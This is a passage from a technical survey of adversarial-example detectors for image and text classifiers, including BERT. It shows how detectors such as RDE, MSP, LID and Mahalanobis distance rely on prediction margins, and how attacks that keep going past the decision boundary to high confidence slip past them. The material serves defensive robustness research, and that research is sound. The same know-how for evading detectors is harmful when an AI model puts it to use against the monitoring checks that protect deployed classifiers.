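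Confounding between the margin and the score is harder to avoid. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 clean photographs are sharp and have large margins, and the other 100 are blurred and have small ones. An attacker alters another 1,000 photographs, also 900 sharp and 100 blurred, and leaves them all with small margins. The attack doesn't affect sharpness, so a detector that scores only sharpness has an AUROC of 0.5 on the whole set. But among the photographs with small margins, all the clean ones are blurred and 90% of the attacked ones are sharp, so the same detector has an AUROC of 0.95 there.

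Smit and colleagues call a variable with two causes, such as the margin here, a collider. Selecting on a collider creates an association between its causes. If "adversarial structure" means any property that separates attacked from clean inputs of equal margin, sharpness qualifies in this example, even though the attack didn't produce it. Sharpness could still help a detector, because a sharp photograph on which two classes nearly tie is suspicious.

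### Hard cases

The table applies the definitions to five awkward inputs. The rule in the last column flags any input with a probability gap below 0.2.

| Input | Adversarial example? | Probability gap | Result of the small-gap rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered lukewarm review, 0.52 to 0.48 | No | 0.04 | False alarm |
| Unaltered review, wrong label at 0.97 | No | 0.94 | Correctly passes it |
| Attacked review, wrong label at 0.95 | Yes | 0.90 | Misses it |
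| Altered image whose label did not flip | No | 0.13 | Flags a failed attack |
| Review whose real meaning the attack changed | No | Probably small | Flags it, and the benchmark counts a success |

A margin-based detector cannot tell an unaltered input near the decision boundary from an attack. Ngnawé and colleagues say their method would flag their adversarial examples just as it flags clean inputs near the boundary. This is not a fault in their method, because it looks for fragile predictions. In a detector of attacks, flagging a clean input is a false alarm, but these false alarms will barely affect the results if the test set contains few such inputs.

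In the second row, the classifier is confidently wrong. Nobody attacked the review, so an attack detector should not flag it, even though an operator might want a warning. A detector that flags such reviews may be useful for detecting errors, but that needs a different test.

The confident adversarial example is still an adversarial example. The definition in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), for instance, sets no condition on confidence. A claim that a detector "responds to the margin" has to specify how the margin is measured, because a rule based on input distance might flag this review even though the small-gap rule does not.

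The image whose label did not flip is neither clean nor adversarial. The gap of 0.13 comes from the linear PGD example, one step before the label flips. A margin-based detector and a pixel-trace detector might both flag the image at that point, so testing it there doesn't help tell them apart. Testing it three steps earlier would, because the gap is still 0.61 but each pixel has already moved by 4/255. A detector that flags the image at that earlier step is responding to something other than a small gap.

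The last row covers cases like the "bad sheen" review, where the classifier was right to change its label. If the attack stopped as soon as the label flipped, the gap is probably small, so the benchmark counts it as a success when a detector flags a near-tie on a genuinely negative review, and as a miss when the detector passes it. Yin and colleagues asked people to relabel attacked texts and found more such cases among their detector's misses than among its successes.

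Their definition requires only a changed prediction, f(x*) ≠ f(x), so it would also include an alteration that corrects a mistake. They avoid this by attacking only inputs that the classifier labels correctly.

### Detectors with no access to the classifier

Some detectors use only the input. They cannot measure the margin, which depends on the classifier, so a good result from one of them needs another explanation.

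Corbino (2026), in *A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations*, computes the ratio

T = (gradient energy of the image) / (sum of squared pixel values)

The gradient energy is a weighted sum of squared changes in brightness across the image. In a natural photograph, most of this energy lies along edges, while FGSM and PGD spread fine noise over the whole image. "Mimetic" refers to the numerical method for approximating the gradient. The detector needs no training, only a threshold on T taken from clean images.

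Corbino tested it on one photograph of peppers, which the network SqueezeNet labelled "bell pepper" with a probability of 0.41. With a budget of 16/255, FGSM changed the label to "doormat" and raised T to between 4.1 and 5.0 times its clean value, depending on the accuracy of the gradient approximation. Twenty steps of PGD changed the label to "maraca" with a probability of about 1 and raised T to between 1.9 and 2.2 times its clean value. A rule that flags small gaps would have wrongly ranked the clean photograph as more suspicious than the PGD version, because the clean photograph's gap is at most 0.41 and the PGD version's is close to 1.

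Corbino also added a smooth wave with the same maximum change per pixel as the attacks. T stayed within 1% of its clean value, so it responds to how fine the pattern is and not only to how strong it is. This control doesn't test the role of the margin, because he reports only T for it and not SqueezeNet's output. A single photograph also can't provide a false positive rate, and a clean picture of gravel might well have a higher T than the attacked picture of peppers.

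Perturbation size can still link such a detector to the margin, because it is a common cause of changes in both the noise and the margin. In the linear PGD example, every step adds noise and moves the logits, so the margin shrinks until the label flips and then grows. A detector that measures only noise will therefore correlate with the margin, in a direction that depends on where the attacks stop. But this link isn't fixed. In Corbino's test, PGD made the network almost certain of the wrong class yet left less fine noise than FGSM.

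Results for text show the same indirect link. One of the detectors in Yin and colleagues' comparison uses the language model GPT-2 to score how improbable a text is (its perplexity), with no input from the classifier under attack. When the attacks continued to the far-boundary threshold, this detector's AUROC rose in 13 of 16 combinations of dataset and attack. For TextFooler on short film reviews, it rose from 0.724 to 0.806. These increases probably occurred because longer attacks replace more words and so produce stranger sentences. The AUROC fell in the other three combinations, all on SNLI, with the largest drop from 0.855 to 0.763. Selection may also explain some of the change, since the far-boundary set includes only texts on which the attack reached the higher probability. A detector's result can therefore change with the stopping rule even if the detector has no access to the margin.

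A detector that doesn't rely on the margin can still rely on other shortcuts. Kim, Kim and Woo (2026), in *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection*, tried to detect images altered to fool deepfake detectors. They cropped each image in three ways, recorded how far the outputs of eight deepfake detectors shifted, and trained a random forest on the resulting 24 numbers. It separated adversarial images from unattacked fakes with an AUROC of 0.981. This method uses classifier outputs, so it isn't independent of the classifier as Corbino's is, but the shortcut they found involved the image files, not the margin.

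Kim and colleagues altered twenty real photographs in harmless ways and compared the resulting shifts with those of adversarial images. JPEG compression at quality settings of 50, 70 and 80 produced nearly the same pattern as the adversarial images, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.96, where 1 means the same direction. They also tested images from a deepfake competition, whose compression quality they had to estimate from visible block patterns. The false positive rate was 87.2% at estimated qualities below 50 and 6.7% at 90 or above.

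They then tried a feature detector, which ranked compressed real photographs as *more* suspicious than adversarial images, with AUROCs of 0.182 and 0.072 on two networks at quality 80. Equalising the margins would not by itself stop a detector from relying on compression. If the attacked and clean images in a test differ in how heavily they were compressed, a detector can separate the two groups at every margin by responding to the compression.

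## The far-boundary test of text detectors

Yin and colleagues tested the margin explanation for text by changing the stopping rule so that attacks left larger margins. They started from RDE (robust density estimation), the density-based detector mentioned earlier, which caught attacks with smaller margins than those it missed. At the time, RDE was the leading text detector among those that need no attacked texts for training. Yin and colleagues ran it and several other detectors on the new attacks.

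### Continuing the attack after the flip

An ordinary text attack ends when f(x*) ≠ f(x). The far-boundary version keeps the same constraints on grammar and meaning but also requires

p(f(x*) | x*) ≥ ε

where ε is the threshold described earlier: 0.9, or 0.7 for SNLI, chosen to make the average probability about equal for attacked and clean texts.

In one of the paper's examples, the original text includes the claim that the Steelers, an American football team, "still rock with six rings". Replacing "rock" with "trembles" flipped the label, with a probability of 57% for the wrong class. The far-boundary attack also replaced "still" with "again" and reached 95%. A higher probability doesn't always take more changes. In a headline about the "Video Game Awards", both attacks changed a single word. The ordinary attack changed "Video" to "tv" and stopped at 57%, while the far-boundary attack changed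 "Game" to "play" and reached 90%.

The extra condition hinders an attacker who uses TextFooler very little. Against BERT on SST-2, a set of short film reviews, it lowered the attack's success rate from 95.1% to 94.8% and raised the average number of queries from 95 to 108. Success rates fell more for weaker attacks. For example, the rate for the Pruthi attack, which introduces spelling errors, fell from 36.0% to 27.3% on the same reviews.

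Yin and colleagues also checked whether the longer search damages the text. They took 50 examples from each of three attacks on SST-2 and Yelp (restaurant reviews), counted grammatical errors with an automatic checker, and asked crowd workers to rate from 1 to 5 how well the altered text kept its meaning.

| Dataset | Grammatical errors relative to the original: ordinary → far-boundary | Meaning preserved (1–5): ordinary → far-boundary |
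|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 1.117 → 1.129 | 3.960 → 3.900 |
| Yelp | 1.209 → 1.233 | 4.113 → 4.082 |

The differences are small, but these averages leave out the other two datasets and can hide individual failures. In one far-boundary example, an investment "over the next five years" becomes one over the next five decades. The topic is still the same, so the text counts as an adversarial example, even though its meaning has clearly changed.

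### What the detectors measure

The main tests used four datasets. SST-2 and Yelp have two classes, AGNews has four news topics, and SNLI has three relations between a pair of sentences. The attacks TextFooler and BAE replace words (BAE with ones from a language model), and the attacks Pruthi and TextBugger alter characters. Each test set had equal numbers of attacked and clean texts, drawn from different originals. The classifier was BERT unless stated otherwise.

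The MSP and the GPT-2 perplexity detector are already familiar. The other three detectors need more explanation.

Attackers' synonyms tend to be rare words, so FGWS (frequency-guided word substitutions) replaces the rare words in a text with common synonyms and measures how much the classifier's prediction changes. This score depends on the margin, because the same swap changes the prediction more near a tie. With two classes, a swap that lowers the logit margin by 1 reduces a top probability of 0.52 by about 0.24, but reduces one of 0.95 by only about 0.08.

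*Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Yoo, Jang and colleagues, 2022) introduced RDE. RDE compresses the 768 numbers that the network computes just before its final layer to 100 numbers. It then fits a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution to the training texts of each class, using an estimation method that ignores outliers. It treats a new text as suspicious if the text has a low density under the distribution of its *predicted* class.

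A one-dimensional example with invented numbers shows how this depends on the margin. Two classes are centred at −3 and +3, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the classifier's probabilities match these distributions. If an attack pushes a text from the negative side to the tie at 0, the density there is only 1% of the positive class's peak. Continuing the attack to a probability of 0.9 moves the text to 0.37 and raises the density to 3% of the peak, so RDE would still flag it. If the centres are instead at −1 and +1, the classes overlap, and a probability of 0.9 puts the text at 1.10, almost exactly at the centre of the positive class, where the density peaks. The same ε can therefore leave RDE almost unaffected or defeat it completely, depending on how well the classes separate.

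Yin and colleagues added a baseline of their own, DIST. For each class it averages the distance from the text to its 600 nearest training texts in that class. The score is

d(predicted class) − min d(other classes)

This is zero when the text is equally far from two classes, so DIST is in effect a margin measured in the network's features instead of its outputs.

### What changed under far-boundary attacks

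The table shows one combination where the results changed a lot and one where they hardly changed. "Detected" is the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 10%. ADDMU is the detector Yin and colleagues propose.

| Detector | SST-2, TextFooler: detected (%) | SST-2, TextFooler: AUROC | Yelp, BAE: detected (%) | Yelp, BAE: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 64.0 → 31.2 | 0.880 → 0.819 | 68.3 → 69.1 | 0.895 → 0.883 |
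| RDE | 62.9 → 31.9 | 0.865 → 0.815 | 65.2 → 66.4 | 0.891 → 0.881 |
| DIST | 64.0 → 20.7 | 0.879 → 0.816 | 68.0 → 69.7 | 0.894 → 0.884 |
| FGWS | 62.9 → 61.8 | 0.765 → 0.779 | 54.9 → 51.9 | 0.680 → 0.659 |
| Perplexity | 31.2 → 41.9 | 0.724 → 0.806 | 23.6 → 28.5 | 0.701 → 0.730 |
| ADDMU | 67.1 → 62.0 | 0.888 → 0.880 | 72.5 → 76.3 | 0.901 → 0.906 |

The AUROC of the MSP, DIST and RDE fell in all 16 combinations of dataset and attack, by an average of 0.059, 0.047 and 0.041 respectively. The AUROC of perplexity rose by 0.015 on average, and that of FGWS, which was only run on the two word-level attacks, rose by 0.014. The three detectors that got worse are the ones that depend most directly on how the classifier separates its classes, and the MSP, which measures nothing else, fell the most. This is decent evidence that RDE's score depends on the margin, although a longer attack also changes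 other things, such as which words it replaces.

The MSP also had a higher AUROC than RDE in 11 of the 16 combinations with ordinary attacks. Yin and colleagues suggest that class-based detectors such as RDE and DIST merely approximate the softmax probabilities. Yoo and colleagues had reported that RDE had the best AUROC in 29 of 30 combinations, but they compared it with perplexity, FGWS and a simpler density estimate, not with the MSP.

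The comparison is less clear on Yelp. For TextFooler, Yoo and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.964 for RDE, but Yin and colleagues got 0.896 in their rerun, slightly below the MSP's 0.906. If the original figure is right, RDE did much better than the MSP on that dataset. Neither paper explains the difference between the two RDE results.

The SNLI results don't fit the approximation explanation very well either. On far-boundary BAE attacks, RDE had an AUROC of 0.740 and the MSP had 0.626. RDE may be responding to something other than the margin here. But SNLI has three classes, so the MSP doesn't determine the probability gap, and RDE may track that gap better than the MSP does.

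The far-boundary attacks did not remove all of the margin signal on SST-2 and Yelp. With two classes, the MSP ranks texts exactly as the probability gap does, so its AUROC would be 0.5 if attacked and clean texts had the same distribution of gaps. It was between 0.704 and 0.884, which means that a random far-boundary text had a smaller gap than a random clean one at least 70% of the time. This can happen even when the average gaps are equal, because the distributions can still differ. The most extreme case is BAE on Yelp. Most clean Yelp reviews presumably have probabilities very close to 1, so a review given the wrong label with probability 0.92 still stands out, and a detector can keep its score there without finding any trace of the attack.

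That can't be the whole explanation for Yelp, though. With TextFooler on the same dataset at the same ε, RDE's detection rate fell from 72.0% to 31.5%, while the MSP's fell only from 73.9% to 66.0%. RDE's features were more vulnerable than the output probabilities, and the paper doesn't explain why.

Some of the smaller differences may be noise. The far-boundary sets for SST-2 contain 295 texts for TextFooler, 207 for TextBugger, 164 for BAE and 90 for Pruthi. With 90 texts, one more detection raises the detection rate by 1.1 percentage points.

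### Was it worse than guessing?

Yin and colleagues write that existing detectors perform "worse than random guess" on far-boundary examples. They base this on F1 scores below 50%. On SST-2, RDE scored 45.0% against TextFooler and 30.8% against Pruthi. On Yelp, it scored 44.6% and 47.9% against the same attacks.

An F1 of 50% is the wrong benchmark here. On a balanced test set, with true positive rate T and false positive rate F,

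F1 = 2T / (1 + T + F)

The paper's detectors were set to a false positive rate of 10%. Guessing at that rate gives T = F = 0.1 and, as calculated earlier, an F1 of about 17%. A coin toss has an F1 of 50% because it flags half of everything (T = F = 0.5). To reach an F1 of 50% with a false positive rate of 10%, a detector has to catch 36.7% of attacks, more than three times as many as guessing would. RDE's F1 of 45.0% corresponds to catching 31.9%.

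Every AUROC in the far-boundary tests on BERT was also above 0.5. RDE's lowest was 0.725, and the lowest for any detector was 0.571 (FGWS on SST-2 with BAE). At the 10% operating point, MSP fell to the level of guessing once, catching 10.2% of far-boundary Pruthi attacks on SNLI, but its AUROC on those attacks was 0.645. "Worse than random" is therefore too strong, although the drop is real and losing half the detections matters to anyone who relies on the detector.

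In a small experiment with a BiLSTM, an older type of network, RDE did worse on ordinary attacks than on far-boundary ones. Its F1 was 15.6% on ordinary TextFooler attacks and 24.0% on far-boundary ones. For BAE, the figures were 21.2% and 33.3%. By the formula above, RDE caught about 15% of the far-boundary TextFooler examples but only 9% of the ordinary ones, which is the one result in the paper below the guessing level. So RDE isn't always better at catching texts near a tie. That depends on the network whose features it uses.

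Detection rates fell so much more than AUROCs because the MSP flags texts with the lowest top probabilities first. With two classes, some clean texts have a top probability below 0.9, but no far-boundary texts do. Suppose that out of 100 clean texts, 8 have a top probability below 0.9, 12 have one between 0.9 and 0.99, and 80 have a higher one. Out of 100 attacked texts, 60 are between 0.9 and 0.99 and 40 are higher. At a false positive rate of 10%, 8 of the MSP's 10 false alarms are below 0.9, where there are no attacked texts. If attacked and clean texts are evenly mixed between 0.9 and 0.99, the MSP catches about 10 attacked texts before it reaches its limit of 10 false alarms. A rule that ignored everything below 0.9 and started flagging just above it would catch about 50.

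That rule also uses only the margin. Beating the MSP on far-boundary attacks therefore doesn't show that a detector responds to anything besides the margin, because a better margin rule could beat the MSP too.

### ADDMU's two uncertainty scores

ADDMU is based on the idea that a classifier can give a wrong label a high probability even when its prediction is uncertain in ways that a single output doesn't show. ADDMU measures this uncertainty in two ways.

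Model uncertainty (MU) comes from dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of the network. ADDMU runs the same text through the network N times with different parts switched off. If p_ij is the probability of class i in run j, and p̄_i is its average over the runs, then

MU(x) = (1/K) Σᵢ (1/N) Σⱼ (p_ij − p̄_i)²

where K is the number of classes. This is the variance of the probabilities, averaged over the classes. The BERT tests used ten runs with 20% of units dropped, and also averaged the result over ten lightly masked copies of the text.

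Data uncertainty (DU) leaves the network alone and changes the text, by replacing random words with a mask symbol. If y is the label of the original text and x₁ to x_N are the masked copies, then

DU(x) = (1/N) Σⱼ (1 − p_y(xⱼ))

For the three datasets other than SNLI, ADDMU made 100 copies, 25 each with 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the words masked.

The two scores are on different scales, so ADDMU converts each to a p-value: the share of clean reference texts with a score at least as high. It then combines the p-values q_m and q_d by Fisher's method, which uses the statistic

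−2 (ln q_m + ln q_d)

If the text is clean and the two p-values are independent, this statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with four degrees of freedom. For q_m = 0.05 and q_d = 0.10 it is 10.6, which corresponds to a combined p-value of about 0.03. The two p-values are probably not independent, because a text near a tie will tend to score high on both measures, so the combined p-value shouldn't be read as the actual false alarm rate. The paper's results don't rely on independence, because the ranking of texts depends only on the product q_m · q_d and the paper sets its thresholds from the false positive rate.

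### Is data uncertainty a margin in disguise?

By its formula, DU is a margin averaged over a neighbourhood. With no masking, every copy equals the original and DU is exactly one minus the MSP. With two classes, let gⱼ be the probability of the original label minus that of the other class on copy j, so that gⱼ is negative if masking flips the label. Since p_y(xⱼ) = (1 + gⱼ)/2,

DU(x) = (1 − ḡ)/2

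where ḡ is the average of the gⱼ. DU therefore ranks texts by their average signed probability gap over the masked copies.

The neighbourhood margin can still carry information that the text's own margin lacks, because two texts with the same probability of 0.95 can respond differently to masking. If the label of one depends on two words that an attacker planted, hiding either word may lower the probability sharply. The other text may change less because many of its words support its label. Whether this happens often enough to matter is a question about stability scores in general.

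The separate results for DU point that way, though not conclusively. For TextFooler with BERT, the AUROCs were:

| Dataset | MSP: ordinary → far-boundary | DU: ordinary → far-boundary | MU: ordinary → far-boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.880 → 0.819 | 0.878 → 0.845 | 0.859 → 0.854 |
| AGNews | 0.975 → 0.915 | 0.983 → 0.975 | 0.945 → 0.965 |
| Yelp | 0.906 → 0.871 | 0.906 → 0.884 | 0.901 → 0.891 |
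| SNLI | 0.836 → 0.751 | 0.856 → 0.782 | 0.891 → 0.870 |

On the two-class datasets, DU detected ordinary attacks about as well as the MSP did and far-boundary attacks somewhat better. Its performance still dropped considerably on SNLI, where the texts average about eight words and masking one word can remove most of the content.

MU held up best, which is a little surprising because it also depends on the margin. With two classes, a small random change in the logit margin changes the probability by about p(1 − p) times as much, so the variance of the probability scales with the square of that factor. For the same logit variation, MU would be about 28 times higher at a top probability of 0.52 than at 0.95. Yet MU lost at most 0.021 in these four comparisons, and it gained on AGNews. Either the logits of far-boundary texts vary more under dropout, or MU is detecting the margin differences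 that remained after the far-boundary attacks. The published results don't show which, because nobody compared texts with equal margins.

Averaging RDE's score over masked copies also raised its detection of far-boundary TextFooler attacks, from 71.9% to 90.8% on AGNews and from 31.5% to 61.5% on Yelp, but lowered it from 43.1% to 37.6% on SNLI.

ADDMU as a whole had the highest AUROC in all 32 tests on BERT, ordinary and far-boundary. Its lead over the MSP was small on ordinary TextFooler attacks (0.008 to 0.011, except on SNLI) and larger on the far-boundary versions (0.026 to 0.124). Yin and colleagues' claim that ADDMU keeps more than 90% of its performance under far-boundary attacks holds for the AUROC but not for the detection rate. The detection rate fell from 73.3% to 50.5% for TextBugger on SST-2, for example, and from 68.9% to 53.6% for TextFooler on SNLI. On RoBERTa, a variant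 of BERT, far-boundary TextFooler attacks on SST-2 cut ADDMU's detection rate from 78.4% to 54.6%, just below the MSP's 55.3%.

### Attacks that changed the true label

Yin and colleagues showed by relabelling that some of the examples ADDMU missed weren't adversarial. The table gives the share of attacked reviews to which crowd workers gave the opposite of the original label.

| Dataset and attack | Label changed among detected texts (%) | Label changed among missed texts (%) |
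|---|---|---|
| SST-2, TextFooler | 12.9 | 36.0 |
| SST-2, BAE | 13.6 | 59.7 |
| Yelp, TextFooler | 21.1 | 41.1 |
| Yelp, BAE | 22.9 | 42.5 |

The "bad sheen" review is one of the BAE attacks on SST-2 that ADDMU missed. The true label had changed in 59.7% of these missed attacks. The paper describes this as more than half of "the examples" for BAE on SST-2, but the figure leaves out the 45.9% of attacks that ADDMU caught. If the relabelled texts are representative, the true label changed in about 39% of all BAE attacks on SST-2.

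A rough correction from the same numbers, leaving out the texts whose true label changed, would raise ADDMU's detection rate on SST-2 from 46% to about 65% for BAE and from 67% to about 74% for TextFooler. A large part of the apparent difference in how hard the two attacks are to detect therefore comes from how often they produce valid adversarial examples.

The relabelling appears to cover only ordinary attacks, since the F1 scores printed beside it are for those attacks. The far-boundary texts may therefore include some whose true label has changed. For example, an attack can make a sentiment classifier 90% sure that a review is negative by rewriting the review so that it really is negative. If the stricter stopping rule selects more such texts, some of the detectors' extra "misses" are correct decisions. The ratings of preserved meaning fell only slightly, which argues against a big effect,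 but a five-point rating of meaning doesn't directly test whether the label still holds.

### What the RDE paper had already reported

Yoo and colleagues had seen this weakness in their own detector. They reasoned that an attacker who knows how RDE works would continue past the decision boundary towards the features of the wrong class. So they ran TextFooler and PWWS, another word-substitution attack, on IMDB film reviews until the wrong class had a probability above 0.9.

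| Attack and classifier | RDE's AUROC: ordinary | RDE's AUROC: continued past 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler, BERT | 0.977 | 0.947 |
| TextFooler, RoBERTa | 0.986 | 0.929 |
| PWWS, BERT | 0.952 | 0.924 |
| PWWS, RoBERTa | 0.972 | 0.920 |

Perplexity and FGWS improved in all four cases, as they mostly did in the later tests with TextFooler. Yin and colleagues acknowledge this experiment but say that the problem is more severe than it suggested. RDE's AUROC fell by similar amounts in the two papers, though. It lost between 0.028 and 0.057 here and 0.041 on average in the later tests, where the largest loss was 0.080. The later paper mostly adds the detection rate at a fixed false positive rate, which fell by half in several cases. The earlier paper doesn't report this rate for these attacks.

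Yoo and colleagues also proposed briefly retraining the classifier to be as undecided as possible about attacked texts, which pushes such texts towards the decision boundary in feature space. They used 80 texts from attacks that had stopped as soon as the predicted label changed. The retraining brought RDE's AUROC on the continued attacks back up to between 0.942 and 0.956, with almost no effect on the classifier's accuracy. It works by giving attacked texts smaller margins again, so RDE remains as dependent on the margin as before, and an attacker who measured the retrained classifier's probabilities could continue the attack for longer.

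They also tried a stronger attack, which continued until the classifier was almost completely sure of the wrong class. This attack evaded RDE, but its texts had more grammatical errors, higher perplexity and less similarity to the originals. So raising the probability of the wrong class to 0.9 seems to do little damage to the text, while raising it to near-certainty does noticeably more.

### Later text detectors

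The far-boundary test doesn't seem to have become standard. *Toward Stronger Textual Attack Detectors* (Colombo, Picot and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark with nine attacks, three datasets and two types of classifier. Its main results don't include far-boundary versions of the attacks or a comparison with the MSP. The paper's detector, LAROUSSE, measures how deep a text lies within the cloud of training texts of its predicted class, and had an average AUROC of 0.920 on BERT.

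One of their comparisons does bear on the margin. They also ran a simpler detector, which measures the distance to the centre of the predicted class, adjusted for the spread of the training texts. When this detector used the network's internal features, it wrongly flagged 49.7% of clean texts in order to catch 90% of attacks. When it used only the logits (two numbers for the film reviews and four for the news), the false positive rate fell to 32.3%, almost the same as LAROUSSE's 32.1%. So for the attacks in this benchmark, the classifier's output scores contained most of the information a detector needed. Logits contain more than the margin, however, since two texts can have the same margin but logits with different totals.

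Other detectors also change the text and watch the prediction, as DU does. Wang, Xiong and He (2021), in *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote*, make 25 copies of a text with random synonyms, add up the logits, and flag the text if the total is highest for a different label. With two classes, this flags a text when its average signed logit margin over the copies is negative, so the score is again a neighbourhood margin, with a fixed threshold of zero. In a preliminary experiment on news items, using TextFooler as the attack, they masked 40% of the words at random. About half of the attacked texts returned to their correct label, while the classifier's accuracy on clean texts stayed above 90%. Yin and colleagues list this detector among the works whose limitations they demonstrate, but their tables don't include it.

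It is unclear how much of that recovery would survive a far-boundary attack. *Masked Language Model Based Textual Adversarial Example Detection* (2023) explains that masking works against TextFooler because TextFooler's examples lie close to the decision boundary, so removing words easily undoes the attack. If so, masking should work less well once the attack has continued to 0.9. DU's results are consistent with this, but the losses were small except on SNLI.

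*RedHerring Attack* (2025) also returns to low confidence as an explicit signal. It describes an attack that sets off the detector without lowering the classifier's confidence. As an initial defence, it proposes treating low classifier confidence as a sign of a real attack when making the final decision. A far-boundary attack would be hard to catch this way, because it stops only once the classifier is confident again.

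## Image detectors against high-confidence attacks

Researchers studying image detectors encountered this problem several years before the tests on text. The Carlini-Wagner attack lets a researcher vary the margin by changing κ, the required lead in logits. Between 2017 and 2019, several groups examined how attack confidence affects detectors that use a network's internal features. None of these detectors takes the margin as an input, but each can detect it indirectly.

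### Kernel density, LID and Mahalanobis distance

Feinman and colleagues proposed kernel density (KD) in 2017. It measures how many training images of the predicted class lie close to the input in the network's last hidden layer. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* gives the score of an input x with predicted class t as

KD(x) = (1/|Xₜ|) Σ exp(−‖h(x) − h(s)‖² / σ²)

where h is the output of that layer, the sum runs over the training images s in Xₜ (those labelled t), and σ sets the distance scale. The paper prints the exponent without the minus sign, which must be a slip, since the most distant images would then count most. With σ = 1, a training image at distance 1 adds 0.37 to the sum and one at distance 3 adds 0.0001. A low score is suspicious. Like RDE, KD can follow the margin because an attack that stops at a tie may leave the image in the sparse region between two classes,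 although KD doesn't assume a bell-shaped distribution for each class.

Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) measures how the neighbours of an input spread out with distance. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, built a detector from it:

1. Draw a random batch of training images (100 can be enough) and run them and the input through the network.
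2. At each layer, find the input's k nearest neighbours in the batch (20 can be enough) and record their distances r₁ to rₖ, from nearest to farthest.
3. Compute LID = −1 / [(1/k) Σ log(rᵢ/rₖ)] for each layer.
4. Train a classifier on these values, with attacked images on one side and clean and noisy images on the other. The noise is as large as the attack's change, so that the detector doesn't learn to flag noise of any kind.

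The name comes from the ideal case in which the data fill an m-dimensional surface evenly and LID equals m. Four invented neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 give an LID of 1.7. Moving them all three units farther away, to 4, 5, 6 and 7, raises it to 3.8. LID is therefore high for an input that is roughly equally far from all its neighbours, as an image lying between two classes might be. Ma and colleagues expect the neighbours of an attacked image to come from more than one of the surfaces on which natural images lie. They also give a reason that doesn't involve ties between classes. An attack can change every pixel, so it can push the image off these surfaces in directions that natural images never take. They left the effect of attack confidence to future work.

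Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ML-LOO*, describe a third detector, by Lee and colleagues, which fits a Gaussian distribution to each class's features. It computes Mahalanobis distances at several layers and combines them by logistic regression. If all classes share the covariance matrix Σ, the squared distance from features h to the mean μ꜀ of class c is

D꜀² = (h − μ꜀)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ꜀)

and a large distance to even the closest class is suspicious. For two equally common classes, the link to the margin can be worked out exactly. Rescale the features so that Σ is the identity matrix, and put the class means at −a and +a on a line. Let t be the input's position along that line and u its distance from the line. If the classifier's probabilities match the two Gaussians, its logit margin is m = 2a|t|, and the squared distance to the closer mean is

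D² = (a − |t|)² + u² = (a − m/2a)² + u²

The second term, u², can reveal an attack at any margin. The first depends only on the margin, and it falls and then rises as the margin grows. With a = 3, as in one of the RDE examples, it is 9 at a tie, 0 at a margin of 18 and 9 again at a margin of 36. An attack that continues past the tie therefore becomes harder to detect until it reaches the margin of a typical clean image, and easier after that. Real networks won't match two Gaussians this closely, but several of the experiments show the same fall and rise.

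### The kappa sweeps

Carlini and Wagner tested KD in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* without raising the attack's confidence. For each image, they used the closest adversarial example they could find, with the wrong class only just ahead. KD detected these examples on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, the attacked image had a *higher* density than the original 80% of the time. This is hard to explain if KD responds only to small margins, because such a detector should catch these near-ties most easily.

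Feinman and colleagues' second score, based on dropout, equals ADDMU's model uncertainty times the number of classes. On the same kind of attack, it detected 75% of examples on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. So on CIFAR-10, the score computed from the classifier's output detected near-ties, but the one computed from feature density did not.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) report in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that LID cannot detect high-confidence adversarial examples, even when the attacker knows nothing about LID and attacks only the classifier. Their summary table gives an accuracy of 5% on CIFAR-10 for changes of at most 0.031 per pixel on the 0–1 scale.

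LID may have failed because it had been responding to small margins, or because it fails on any attack unlike those in its training set. It learns from attacked images, and Ma and colleagues had trained it on Carlini-Wagner examples with κ = 0.

Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, separated the two readings by training a new detector for each attack and value of κ. They attacked 1,000 correctly classified test images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, using the networks that Ma and colleagues released. They ran the Carlini-Wagner attack and EAD, which is the same attack with an added penalty on the sum of the absolute pixel changes. The table shows the CIFAR-10 results, with EAD's final image selected by the two penalties combined.

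| κ | Carlini-Wagner: AUROC | Carlini-Wagner: detected (%) | EAD: AUROC | EAD: detected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 89.2 | 0.82 | 42.9 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 65.4 | 0.92 | 60.4 |
| 20 | 0.83 | 43.2 | 0.87 | 46.9 |
| 30 | 0.83 | 43.3 | 0.83 | 44.3 |
| 40 | 0.83 | 40.4 | 0.83 | 41.3 |

The AUROC is safer to rely on than the detection rates, because Lu, Chen and Yu don't state the false positive rate behind those rates. For the Carlini-Wagner attack, the AUROC falls from 0.99 to 0.83 as κ rises to 20. Each detector was trained on the same attack it faced, so unfamiliarity can't explain the drop, but a signal that fades as the input moves away from the decision boundary could. On MNIST, the AUROC fell from 0.89 at κ = 0 to 0.78 at κ = 30, then recovered to 0.82 at κ = 40, a shallow version of the fall and rise described above.

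However, LID still separated attacked from clean images fairly well at every κ, with an AUROC that never came near 0.5. It therefore either measures something besides small margins or detects margins that have become too large. Deciding between these explanations requires the clean images' margins.

The EAD results are harder for the margin account to explain. On CIFAR-10 at κ = 0, both attacks require only that the wrong class be ahead, yet LID caught 89.2% of the examples from one and 42.9% from the other. Part of the reason could be overshoot, because κ sets only a minimum lead and the actual lead may be larger. But Chen and colleagues found that EAD leaves low margins, and overshoot wouldn't explain why EAD became easier to detect when κ rose from 0 to 10. The rule for picking the final image also mattered. When EAD kept the candidate with the smallest sum of absolute changes, LID caught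 64.7% at κ = 0 but fewer at κ = 10. On MNIST, the corresponding rates at κ = 0 were all between 58% and 61%, so the large differences between these attacks on CIFAR-10 don't hold across datasets.

### Training on several confidence levels

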